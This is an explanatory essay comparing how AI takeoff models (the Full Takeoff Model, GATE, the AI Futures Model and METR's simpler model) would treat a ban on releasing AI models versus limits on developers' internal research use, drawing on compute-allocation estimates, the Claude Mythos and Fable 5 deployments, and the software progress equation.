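# Restricting AI release versus restricting AI research in takeoff models

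## Selling a model and using it to build the next one

A company that builds advanced AI models can sell access to each new model, and its own researchers and engineers can use the model to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next one. Governments and companies that want to slow AI down, or to make its arrival safer, can restrict either use. The choice matters because the forecasts in which AI improves fastest depend mainly on using models for research. In those forecasts, AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed up the research again.

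This cycle is the research loop. In 1964, I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, described its extreme case, in which building a machine smarter than people would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Forecasters now use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research, or of cognitive work generally, to far exceeding human ability. A takeoff model is a set of equations for projecting how long that period would last and what would lengthen or shorten it.

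Release, also called public or external deployment, means making a model available to customers or the public through a chat app, an interface that other companies build on, or a file that anyone can download. Internal use, or internal deployment, means running the model inside the company that made it. Release and internal use can start at different times. The internal-public gap is how far the best model in use inside a developer is ahead of the best one the public can use. It can be measured in months or in ability, and the two measures can diverge, as with Claude Mythos, discussed below.

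### Where a developer's computing goes

Both uses draw on the same stock of chips, and the leading developers have many of them. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

Some of those chips do training, the process that produces a model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts an enormous body of text and other data well, and further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Running a model after training is called inference. The developer's chips do external inference when a customer asks a chatbot a question, and internal inference when an engineer at the company uses a coding agent to work on its software. Internal inference also includes the developer's tests of its models and the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, a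 form of training that rewards success at a task.

Training the finished product takes up a small part of an AI company's research computing budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Denain and Wu put the share spent on final runs at about 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai. These estimates are very uncertain, because the cost of most runs had to be worked out from the amount of calculation involved and an assumed price per chip-hour. Still, the three companies differ a good deal in size and country, and each spent most of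 the money on trial experiments at various scales, artificial training data, and models that were never released.

Capability research is the experiments, data generation, training and internal inference that make future models more capable. No frontier developer regularly publishes how much of its computing goes to this research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers disclose that share and then reduce it, and includes a hypothetical example of such a disclosure.

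| Use of computing | Share in the example | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | Experiments, data generation, training, and internal inference that supports them |
| Customer traffic that feeds training | 2% | Exchanges with customers that the developer later trains on, directly or in paraphrase |
| Other service to customers | 19% | Chat apps, coding tools, and access for other companies' software |
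| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | Smaller systems that check customer traffic for misuse |
| Other research | 4% | Research that does little or nothing for capability, such as some safety work |
| Idle chips | 7% | Spares, downtime, and new racks not yet in service |

These numbers are illustrative, not reported by any company. Dean and Larsen add the first two rows to get 66% for capability research. Staff use of the company's own models has no separate row. An engineer's coding agent falls under capability research if it is working on the next model, and under other research if it is working on something like a safety test that has no real bearing on capability. Dean and Larsen concede that they cannot draw this line precisely. They also count work that helps both safety and capability as capability research, and a narrower definition would give a figure below 66%.

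Outside estimates suggest that Dean and Larsen's example is roughly right, though its research share may be somewhat high. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 research computing at $4.1 billion and its computing for customers at $2.7 billion, a split of about 60 to 40. In Dean and Larsen's example, research of all kinds takes about 73% of computing if idle chips are excluded and the 2% of traffic is counted as service to customers. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI counted dollars, whereas Dean and Larsen count chip-hours, and because Epoch AI relied on The Information's reporting of Anthropic's finances, which included projections that the company itself considered optimistic. Both figures put research above half, but the evidence does not support much more precision than that.

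The 2026 figures give Anthropic's total spending, but not how it was split between selling models and developing new ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. After growing so quickly, it may well divide its chips differently now than it did in 2025.

### Staff first, customers later

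*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often use new models to advance their AI research before the public gets them, and that this use grows as the models improve. This early internal use was one of the main findings of a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from the leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society.

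The finding rests on testimony. A machine learning researcher at the workshop described well-chosen tasks on which a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. These anecdotes show that the practice exists, but not how long the head start usually lasts or how much faster research goes because of it. Participants disagreed about the speedup. Some expected rapid progress towards highly automated research, while others expected slower progress that levels off early. Toner and colleagues added that if research does speed up, the gap between the best internal systems and the best public ones may widen.

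Use inside the companies has grown since then. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about once a month. This measures how much the researchers rely on the tools, not how much more research they get done.

### Claude Mythos, February to November 2026

Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model, in the winter of 2025–26. It made an early version available to its staff on 24 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and the company's own tests of it. Anthropic first held the model back for a 24-hour review, to gain some assurance that it would not damage the company's internal systems. The company had never before required such a review ahead of widespread internal use.

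Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after staff got access, but declined to release it for general use, mainly because it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The decision was voluntary, and Anthropic noted that its safety policy had not required it.

Anthropic gave partner organisations access to Mythos without releasing it to the public. About 50 had access in early April under a programme named Project Glasswing, and in June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Some partners probably had the model well before the April announcement, as the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argued, so Anthropic's staff may have had it to themselves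 for less than six weeks. This was wide access for an officially unreleased model, but the terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which develop their own AI models, were among the partners and could use Mythos to look for security holes in their software but not to build a competitor.

No such limit applied inside Anthropic. The company wrote in a separate risk report that Mythos Preview was working more autonomously than any earlier Anthropic model. It is less clear how much this helped Anthropic build better models. In the system card, Anthropic judged that AI-accelerated research did not cause the model's unusually large gains over its predecessors, and that the model fell short of the company's threshold for automated research, which is compressing two years of progress into one. It said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for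 any earlier model.

By late June, critics of the delay were counting the months. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay that argues against holding models back from the public while their developers go on using them, gave the wait as "4 months and counting". That is correct for the model named Mythos, and it leaves out what Anthropic had done on 9 June. On that day the company released two versions of a successor, as it recounted in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 went to trusted partners only. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards around it, went to everyone. Three days later a US government export-control order led Anthropic to suspend both, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. (The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own payroll, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*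 (2026) pointed out, so it reached some internal use too.)

So the public first had a model of this class 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did, and had it without interruption from the 18th week. The size of the gap after that depends on the ability being compared. On tests of skills such as writing software exploits, Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model that was already on sale. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on these tests, because its safeguards detect such requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. The gap in hacking ability therefore remained after the release. It was still there in November, when Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offered the newest unrestricted version to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, while the public bought Fable 5.2, which again was the same underlying model.

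Fable 5 closed most of the gap in programming and scientific skill, which the research loop depends on. However, *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions that Anthropic has begun trying to stop customers from using its models for frontier AI research, and customers who are blocked don't have what Anthropic's staff have. By June, the staff may also have moved on to a newer model that outsiders had not heard of. The public learned of the February date only because Anthropic chose to publish it in April.

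Anthropic checked the model for a day before letting its own engineers use it, and offered the public nothing of the same class for 15 weeks. If a law had extended the 15 weeks to a year and left the one-day check alone, the engineers could have kept using the model throughout to build its successor, and the chips in the first row of Dean and Larsen's table would have been used for the same work. But Anthropic might not have had the same money to pay for those chips, the same number of them free for research, the same customer conversations to train on, or the same rivals close behind.

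## How takeoff models divide computing between products and research

A takeoff model can show how lost sales would affect AI research only if its equations link AI sales to chip purchases. The Full Takeoff Model, GATE, the AI Futures Model and a simplified version of the AI Futures Model handle this link differently, so they would predict different effects from the same release ban.

Modellers call a quantity exogenous when they choose its values, usually as a figure for each future year, and endogenous when the model's equations determine it. If computing is exogenous, a developer has the same number of chips in 2029 however much AI it sells. If computing is endogenous, the number of chips depends on something else in the model. When it depends on the size of the economy, for example, a release ban can reduce the number of chips by shrinking the economy.

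All four models track AI progress through effective compute, which is physical computing multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency is how much a given amount of computing achieves, and it improves when researchers find better algorithms or data. Training on twice as many chips with software twice as efficient gives four times the effective compute. A developer that can't afford more chips can therefore still progress by improving its software, and it can use its own unreleased AI models to do that.

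### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson set out the Full Takeoff Model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He wanted to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of it. A task counts if businesses would profit from handing it to AI and could reorganise their work to do so within a year, and if there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task now. Businesses need not have handed the task over, so an AI system that its developer kept entirely to itself could count towards both milestones.

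Davidson treated the time between the milestones as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the more capable AI than the less capable one. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run, which has three factors:

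*effective compute = software efficiency × computing per dollar × dollars spent*

Suppose, for illustration, that each year software efficiency doubles, a dollar buys 50% more computing, and spending on the largest run doubles. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year and covers the 10,000-fold distance in about five years. If spending stopped growing while the other two factors continued, effective compute would only triple each year, and the same distance would take more than eight years. Lost sales would mainly reduce spending, while a developer's private use of AI to find better algorithms would increase software efficiency.

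The world's AI chips go to four uses in the model: training the largest system, running AI to do software research, running AI to do hardware research, and running AI in the rest of the economy. Davidson chose how fast the shares of chips and of world income going to AI development grow. These growth rates jump once AI can do a threshold fraction of the economy's work, because he expected investors to put in much more money after seeing what the technology was worth. The shares stop growing when they reach a ceiling. Like the milestones, the threshold depends on what AI could do, so unless the model is changed, an AI that had never been released could set off the investment boom.

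Spending is also partly endogenous. AI that works in the economy raises GDP, so the same share of GDP provides more money for training runs. A release ban would cut this link.

Davidson calculated the length of takeoff with and without AI's own contribution. In a rough calculation that left out AI's work, takeoff lasted about 8 years. Effective compute in the largest training run grew about fivefold a year at first, then about two and a half times a year once that run's share of the world's chips could no longer grow. The full model, which adds some bottlenecks, gave 12 years without AI's help and 5 years with AI automating research and other work. When he ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, the median was about 3 years, and in one run in ten takeoff lasted less than 10 months.

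Davidson described the 8-year figure as roughly the speed of takeoff if people used AI only for demonstrations. That is stricter than a release ban, because developers couldn't use their own models internally either. A closer estimate for a release ban would lie somewhere between the 5 and 12 years of the full model. AI accounts for the 7-year difference through its combined effects on software research, hardware research and the wider economy. A developer that couldn't release its models could still use them for software research. But companies such as Nvidia do most hardware research and would need access to the developer's model, so a release ban would slow progress in chips as well as GDP growth.

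A temporary delay is harder to represent, because the model has no lag between developing an AI and deploying it. Davidson listed this among its limitations. For his own forecast, he adjusted the results by eye, partly to allow for such lags, and moved the 90th percentile of takeoff length from 12.5 years to 20.

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post introducing a newer model, Davidson's model with its original settings gave 2040 as the date for AI able to do nearly all cognitive work. Chips and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer figures the same equations gave medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

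### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) makes investment in AI depend much more closely on the economy. An imaginary planner runs the whole world economy, with no AI companies, and tries to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. At every moment the planner divides the world's output among consumption, new AI chips, hardware research, software research, and other capital such as factories. The planner also splits the available effective compute between training AI and running it on economic tasks.

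The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. More training automates no new tasks until it reaches a starting point. From there, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same number of additional tasks, until AI can do all of them. If full automation needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the starting point, for instance, a 100-fold increase from there automates half of the remaining tasks. Running the trained AI then supplies "digital workers" for the tasks it can do. Extra running time can also substitute for some training. In Epoch AI's example, running a model 100 times as long on a hard task makes it as capable as a model trained with ten times as much compute.

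Digital workers add to output, and the planner invests some of the extra output in more chips and more research, which improve AI further. Progress depends on continued investment because chips lose value quickly. Epoch AI puts the loss at around 30% a year, so a planner who stopped buying chips would lose about half the stock's value in two years.

Most of the benefit of automation comes late in Epoch AI's model, because it assumes that tasks are complements, so the tasks AI can't yet do limit the value of the tasks it can. If AI does half of the tasks very cheaply but people still have to do the other half by hand, the economy doesn't become enormously productive. The planner would therefore lose little output from a release ban early in the process, but a great deal from one shortly before full automation.

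In GATE, unlike in Davidson's model, AI helps AI research only by enlarging the economy that pays for it. Software efficiency depends on how many dollars the planner spends on software research. Epoch AI chose dollars to avoid tracking how much of the research people did and how much AI did. Users can change how strongly progress responds to spending, to imitate research that relies more or less on people, but that strength is fixed during a run, so a dollar of research doesn't produce more progress as AI becomes a better researcher. GATE also omits AI's effect on research in the rest of the economy, because it holds general productivity constant.

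None of GATE's optional extensions changes this. According to Epoch AI's documentation, they cover investors' uncertainty about how far automation will go, whether displaced workers can move to other tasks, and the benefits of research that don't go to whoever paid for it. The AI Futures Project described both GATE and the Full Takeoff Model as splitting AI research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. That description fits the Full Takeoff Model but conflicts with GATE's equations.

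Much of the computing in Dean and Larsen's breakdown of a developer's chips has no counterpart in GATE, which covers training and serving customers but not experiments or the coding agents that staff use. GATE's planner pays for research with money from output, and divides all the computing between training and work in the economy. GATE therefore has no stock of research chips that a developer could enlarge when it stopped serving customers, and no laboratory where an unreleased model could keep working.

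Users of GATE can limit the size of training runs, tax hardware or subsidize research, among other policies. GATE has no option for a release delay, though a user could imitate one by fixing the share of tasks that AI does while training continues. The planner's response would depend heavily on how long the restriction lasted. In the basic version the planner knows the future, so during a one-year delay it would still have a strong reason to keep building AI for the year after. A permanent ban on new models would make further training almost worthless, and the planner would invest the money elsewhere.

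GATE is a poor guide to how companies would behave, because they have rivals and can use an unreleased model to build a better one. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE can't capture firms' decisions to delay or speed up the deployment of new capabilities, because it has no competing firms or prices. Its documentation also says that the results depend on the assumptions users choose, and that the model is more useful for showing broad patterns than for producing exact numbers.

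### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. The model it released that December follows the research inside a leading AI developer in detail, which GATE does not, but it leaves out the wider economy and improvements in hardware.

The forecasters supply projections of the leading developer's computing and human workforce. In the December version, the computing is divided in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running automated coders, none of which serves customers. The forecasters then use equations to calculate how much research the company gets done.

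People and AI agents share the coding. Each additional coder working in parallel adds less than the one before, and the tasks that AI can't do limit how fast the rest can go. The amount of coding and the computing available for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run. The value of each experiment depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing promising directions and learning from results. More good experiments improve the software, and training with better software raises effective compute. AI trained with more effective compute can do more of the coding and has better taste.

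The AI Futures Project divides the process into three stages and uses the same equations for all of them. In the first, AI takes over coding, ending with an Automated Coder that can replace a developer's entire coding staff. In the second, AI takes over research judgement, ending with a Superhuman AI Researcher that matches the best human researchers and so makes all of them unnecessary. In the third, which the forecasters call the intelligence explosion, AI improves itself without human researchers. In the December version's median case, research taste alone wasn't enough to keep progress accelerating, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would have taken 20% longer than the last. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

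Customers play no part in any of the three stages. If a law stopped the developer from releasing anything, the developer's computing and workforce would follow the same series, and the model would give the same date for every milestone.

Later versions use revenue only as evidence of how capable AI has become. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One compares the leading AI company's annual revenue with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Revenue had been growing tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when its AI could take over all its coding, then use this trend to find the score at which revenue would reach that level. The calculation does not convert revenue into chips. A release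 ban would make revenue a misleading measure of capability. Revenue could level off while the developer's internal models kept improving, and a forecaster who still relied on the old trend would conclude that the Automated Coder was further away than it was.

The other new method, which the forecasters prefer, doesn't have this problem. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In a simplified version, the forecasters assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. All three estimates concern a company's own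 engineers and not its customers, although a lack of customers could still slow the trend if the company had to buy fewer chips.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also made the model better at representing restrictions on research. The new version simulates the training of the leading model, so better algorithms help only after the developer has trained a model that uses them. This change slows takeoff somewhat and lets users test the effect of reducing the computing available for AI development. In December 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026) used the current version to estimate the effect of making developers wait before using a new model for research. The equations include the quantities that such a restriction changes directly, but not the ones a release ban changes.

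Leaving out the economy matters more the longer takeoff lasts. The AI Futures Model does not let faster AI progress attract more investment in chips. ronbodkin (2026) kept this assumption in *AI Takeoff*, a forum post that adapts the model, with computing growing by about 180% a year, and called it reasonable over roughly two years unless there was a market crash. A long ban on releasing new models might cause one. Even without a crash, the assumption is harder to defend over five or ten years, when lost sales would have more time to affect investment.

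Lifland's personal forecasts support the same conclusion. In December 2025 he put the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year at 30%, compared with 26% in the model's results, and within three years at 60%, compared with 43%. His estimates are higher mainly because the model omits AI's effects on hardware research, chip production and the wider economy, and because developers might move to kinds of research that need less computing. Much of the omitted activity happens at other companies, which would need access to the AI, so a release restriction could slow it. On his numbers, the restriction would matter far more to a takeoff lasting several years than to one lasting a few months.

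The dates have moved a good deal since then, mostly because of evidence about coding and research. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without it. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down. If METR is right, the August forecasts underestimated the effect of internal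 AI use, which a release ban would not restrict.

### METR's simpler model

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which describes a smaller model based on the AI Futures Model. Kwa found the original, which has 33 parameters, hard to understand and too sensitive to assumptions about how fast AI's ability to complete long tasks would grow. His version has eight parameters and treats coding and research judgement as a single kind of work.

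Its central idea is that people concentrate on whatever AI can't do. If AI can do a fraction *f* of the work, the human staff can put all their time into the rest, and their effective number on each remaining task rises from *L* to *L*/(1 − *f*). Each of those tasks gets twice as much human effort when AI does half the work, ten times as much at 90%, and a hundred times as much at 99%. Research increases by less than this because additional labour brings diminishing returns and computing also limits progress. The fraction *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it.

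Computing and human labour are again exogenous. Computing grows 2.6-fold each year until 2029, then more slowly. The human workforce doubles each year until 2029, then grows by 10% a year. In the median result, AI does 99% of AI research and development in 2032. Kwa considers this a forecast of when research becomes automated, not of the takeoff that follows, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI's research judgement could become far better than any person's.

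Kwa's model uses a single figure for the computing behind experiments and the computing behind the best AI system, so it doesn't divide computing between products and research. A release ban doesn't change that figure unless the modeller changes it, and the modeller could reasonably raise or lower it. With values in the middle of Kwa's ranges, a 20% cut in computing would immediately slow software progress by about 14%. But a developer that stopped serving customers might instead move the chips to research. In Dean and Larsen's example, moving the 19% of computing used for ordinary service to customers would increase the computing for capability research by about 30%, which would speed up software progress by about 20%. Both calculations treat Kwa's computing figure as research computing and cover only the immediate effect, before the difference in progress accumulates. The model can be used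 to estimate how much each change would matter, but not to predict which one a ban would cause.

### One release ban in four models

Suppose a government banned developers from releasing new models for a year but didn't restrict internal use. This policy would not affect any equation in the AI Futures Model or Kwa's model, so all the dates would stay the same. The lack of effect follows from the modellers' assumption that computing would grow at a certain rate, so it isn't evidence that sales are unimportant to research. To get a different result, someone would have to estimate how much the ban would change the developer's computing and enter the new figures by hand.

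GATE can overstate the effect for the opposite reason. In the model, AI helps research only through the economy, so holding new AI back from the economy also stops it from contributing to better AI. A real developer would keep using its newest model for its own research. GATE could also understate the effect, because its planner can pay for chips from the whole world's output. A year without new products might barely change world output but take away a large part of one company's income.

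The Full Takeoff Model comes closest to separating the two uses, because AI does software research in one sector and works for the rest of the economy in another. A modeller could stop automation in the wider economy and in hardware research while leaving software research running. The budget would still depend on world GDP and Davidson's assumptions about investment, because none of the four models includes a company that funds its research by selling AI.

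| Model | Is release separate from internal use? | Is revenue endogenous? | Where a release delay enters | What the model would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Partly: software research and the wider economy are separate, but new AI reaches both at once | No company revenue; GDP is endogenous and raises spending on AI | The user holds back automation in hardware research and the wider economy | A longer takeoff; with Davidson's best-guess inputs, between 5 and 12 years even for a permanent ban |
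| GATE (2025) | No: AI works only in the economy | No company revenue; world output is endogenous and pays for chips and research | The user fixes the share of tasks that AI does while training continues | Slower growth in output and AI, probably overstated because no internal research continues |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025 and later) | Only internal use appears | No: since August 2026 revenue has helped to date the Automated Coder, but it doesn't pay for chips | Nowhere, unless the user changes the computing figures by hand | No change in any milestone |
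| METR's simpler model (February 2026) | Only internal use appears | No | Nowhere, unless the user changes the computing figures by hand | No change: 99% automation still arrives in 2032 |

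## Why the research loop can run without customers

A release ban left every date in the AI Futures Model unchanged because customers don't appear in the model's equation for software progress. The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology, and takeoff modellers have since applied it to AI. The Full Takeoff Model, the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model use versions in which AI adds to the research, while GATE uses money in place of research.

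### The software progress equation

*growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)*

S is software efficiency. When S doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. R is research input, which covers the people, AI agents and experiment chips that a developer uses to find better algorithms and data. The constant k only sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how well researchers work in parallel. If λ were 1, twice the research input would produce twice the growth. Researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results, so modellers usually set λ lower. At 0.6, twice the input raises growth by about 52%. The exponent β (beta) reflects how fast ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier improvements. At 0.5, each doubling of S cuts growth by about 29% if research input stays the same.

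To keep software improving at a steady rate, a developer has to keep adding research input. In steady growth, each doubling of research input R produces r = λ/β doublings of the software level S. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input. By one 2024 estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a model of given ability to a third each year. Staff and chips at the leading companies also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.

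While people do all the research, r determines how fast a company has to hire and buy chips. If AI agents do all of it instead, better software lets the same chips run more agents, or more capable ones, so research input rises without new hires or chips. If R rises in proportion to S, each doubling of S doubles R, which produces r more doublings of S. Each round of improvement is larger than the last if r is above 1, so growth accelerates, and smaller if r is below 1, so progress continues but slows down.

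Cunningham et al. use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that speeds up while people, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which ability reaches infinity in finite time. The equation allows that case, though physical limits would stop the growth.

Cunningham and colleagues write that the core research loop requires AI's abilities to lead to better algorithms, but not to economic output. They also describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at the kind of optimization that improves AI while remaining much less useful for other work. A developer in that position might have little worth selling even as its research loop speeds up.

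### One toy case, with and without a ban

A small example shows what a release ban does to the equation. All of its values are assumptions chosen for illustration.

Suppose a developer's research input is R = C × S^s, where C is the computing power it gives to capability research, S is the level of its software, and s is how strongly better software raises research input. With s = 1, doubling the software doubles research input. With s = 0.5, doubling the software raises research input by only 41%, because agents can write code and propose ideas much faster but have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Suppose also that λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which makes r = 1.2, that the first doubling of software takes six months, and that the developer never gets any more chips.

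Putting R into the equation makes growth proportional to C^λ × S^(sλ − β), so growth accelerates when r × s is greater than 1. With s = 1, the exponent on S is 0.1, and each doubling of software takes 0.93 times as long as the last. With s = 0.5, the exponent is −0.2, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long. These small differences compound over ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient.

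| | s = 1 | s = 0.5 (experiments are the bottleneck) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3 months | 21 months |
| All ten doublings | 45 months | 121 months |
| All ten, if customers' chips move to research at the start | 38 months | 104 months |

Now suppose a government bans the developer from releasing anything. If the developer keeps the same number of chips on capability research, C doesn't change, and for either value of s, software follows the same month-by-month path as it would without the ban.

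The last row covers a developer that stops serving customers and gives their chips to its researchers. In Dean and Larsen's example of a developer's computing, capability research would go from 66% of the total to 85%. C would rise by 29%, and since 1.29^0.6 is about 1.16, software would improve about 16% faster at once. It would also improve 16% faster at every later level of S, so any given number of doublings would take 14% less time. After a year under the ban, the developer would have reached the point that it would otherwise have reached about two months later. (Kwa's middle values gave about 20% for the same transfer, because progress in his model depends a little more on computing.)

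More chips would speed up the loop but wouldn't change whether it accelerates, because C has no effect on the exponent of S. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction using a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. When it is above 1, the gains from an improvement compound over successive development cycles, and when it is below 1 they fade. In the paper's minimal model, more productive research speeds up progress but does not change the reproduction number.

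The 16% depends on several conditions. The developer has to keep the chips, for example because it owns them or has a lease it can't cancel. If it could return the chips that customers had been paying for, C would stay the same. Its researchers also have to stay and have enough good uses for 29% more chips. The formula gives each extra chip the same value whether or not anyone has a promising experiment for it. Someone also has to keep paying the bills that customers used to pay, which becomes harder the longer the ban lasts.

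A release ban that covers only new models leaves the old ones on sale, and customers who are content with them keep using chips. If half of the traffic stayed, capability research would get about 75% of the computing power and software would improve about 8% faster.

Cunningham and colleagues work out what customers add to the loop. Their fuller condition for self-sustaining acceleration is a sum of three terms, which has to exceed 1:

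- **Core loop.** Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. This is r × s in the toy case.
- **Income that improves training.** More capable AI earns more, which pays for training chips and data.
- **Income that improves research.** The same earnings pay for experiment chips and for running AI researchers.

Income here can mean a whole country's output or one company's revenue. If AI's abilities had no effect on income, the last two terms would be zero and the core loop would stay the same.

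A complete and lasting release ban could therefore end an acceleration only if the core loop was below 1 and customers' money had been lifting the sum above 1. With a core loop of 0.6, for instance, the two income terms would have to add more than 0.4. If the core loop exceeded 1 on its own, losing customers could slow the acceleration but not end it. Cunningham and colleagues put no numbers on the income terms, partly because they expect the wider economic loops to work more slowly.

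### Whether scarce chips would stop a software explosion

A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration that comes entirely from better algorithms and data, with no new chips. A release ban would matter least in this case, because a developer would keep accelerating even if it couldn't buy more chips. Researchers disagree about whether such an explosion can happen. Sceptics mostly accept that AI will speed up AI research, but doubt that the speedup can sustain itself for long without more chips for experiments.

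In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought in March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued from evidence on past software progress that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated the size of the effect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. They thought such an explosion was about 60% likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely to compress more than ten. Those are years of progress at recent rates from chips and software together, so software would also have to make up for the missing growth in chips.

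The main objection is that experiments need chips. If AI labour and experiment chips are strong complements, as tasks are in GATE, a developer that gains a million AI researchers but no more chips will have a long queue of untested ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute labour for experiment chips, using changes in how much of each they used as relative prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

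Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If software doubles in efficiency, a test that used 1,000 chips needs only 500, and the same data centre can run twice as many tests. In the toy case this pushes s back towards 1. The reply works for tests that need a model of a certain ability, but tests that need a training run of a certain physical size, such as checking whether an idea still works on 100,000 chips, use as much compute as before.

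Some evidence suggests that the amount of hardware matters for algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, had improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the largest scale. Many improvements therefore helped mainly developers who were also getting more chips.

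Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a formula in which ability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose both are 100, so ability is 10,000. If automated research raises A to 1,000 and the developer gets no new chips, ability stays at 10,000. They also mention that things may not be this bad, because developers have been adding chips for years and so have had little reason to look for algorithms that don't suit large scale. With a fixed number of chips, developers might look for such algorithms and find them.

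A different worry is that AI will speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose a training process has two necessary steps, each taking half of the computing. Even if AI reduced the computing for one step to zero, the whole process would only become twice as efficient. Progress would speed up briefly, then slow down until AI could improve the other step too.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, 2026) suggests that agents are likely to be slow to improve pre-training, because finding out whether a change works at scale takes a long and expensive run. Prompting and the software around a model are easier to improve, because an agent can try many ideas cheaply and keep the ones that work. These easier gains depend on customers no more than the harder ones do, but they may run out sooner.

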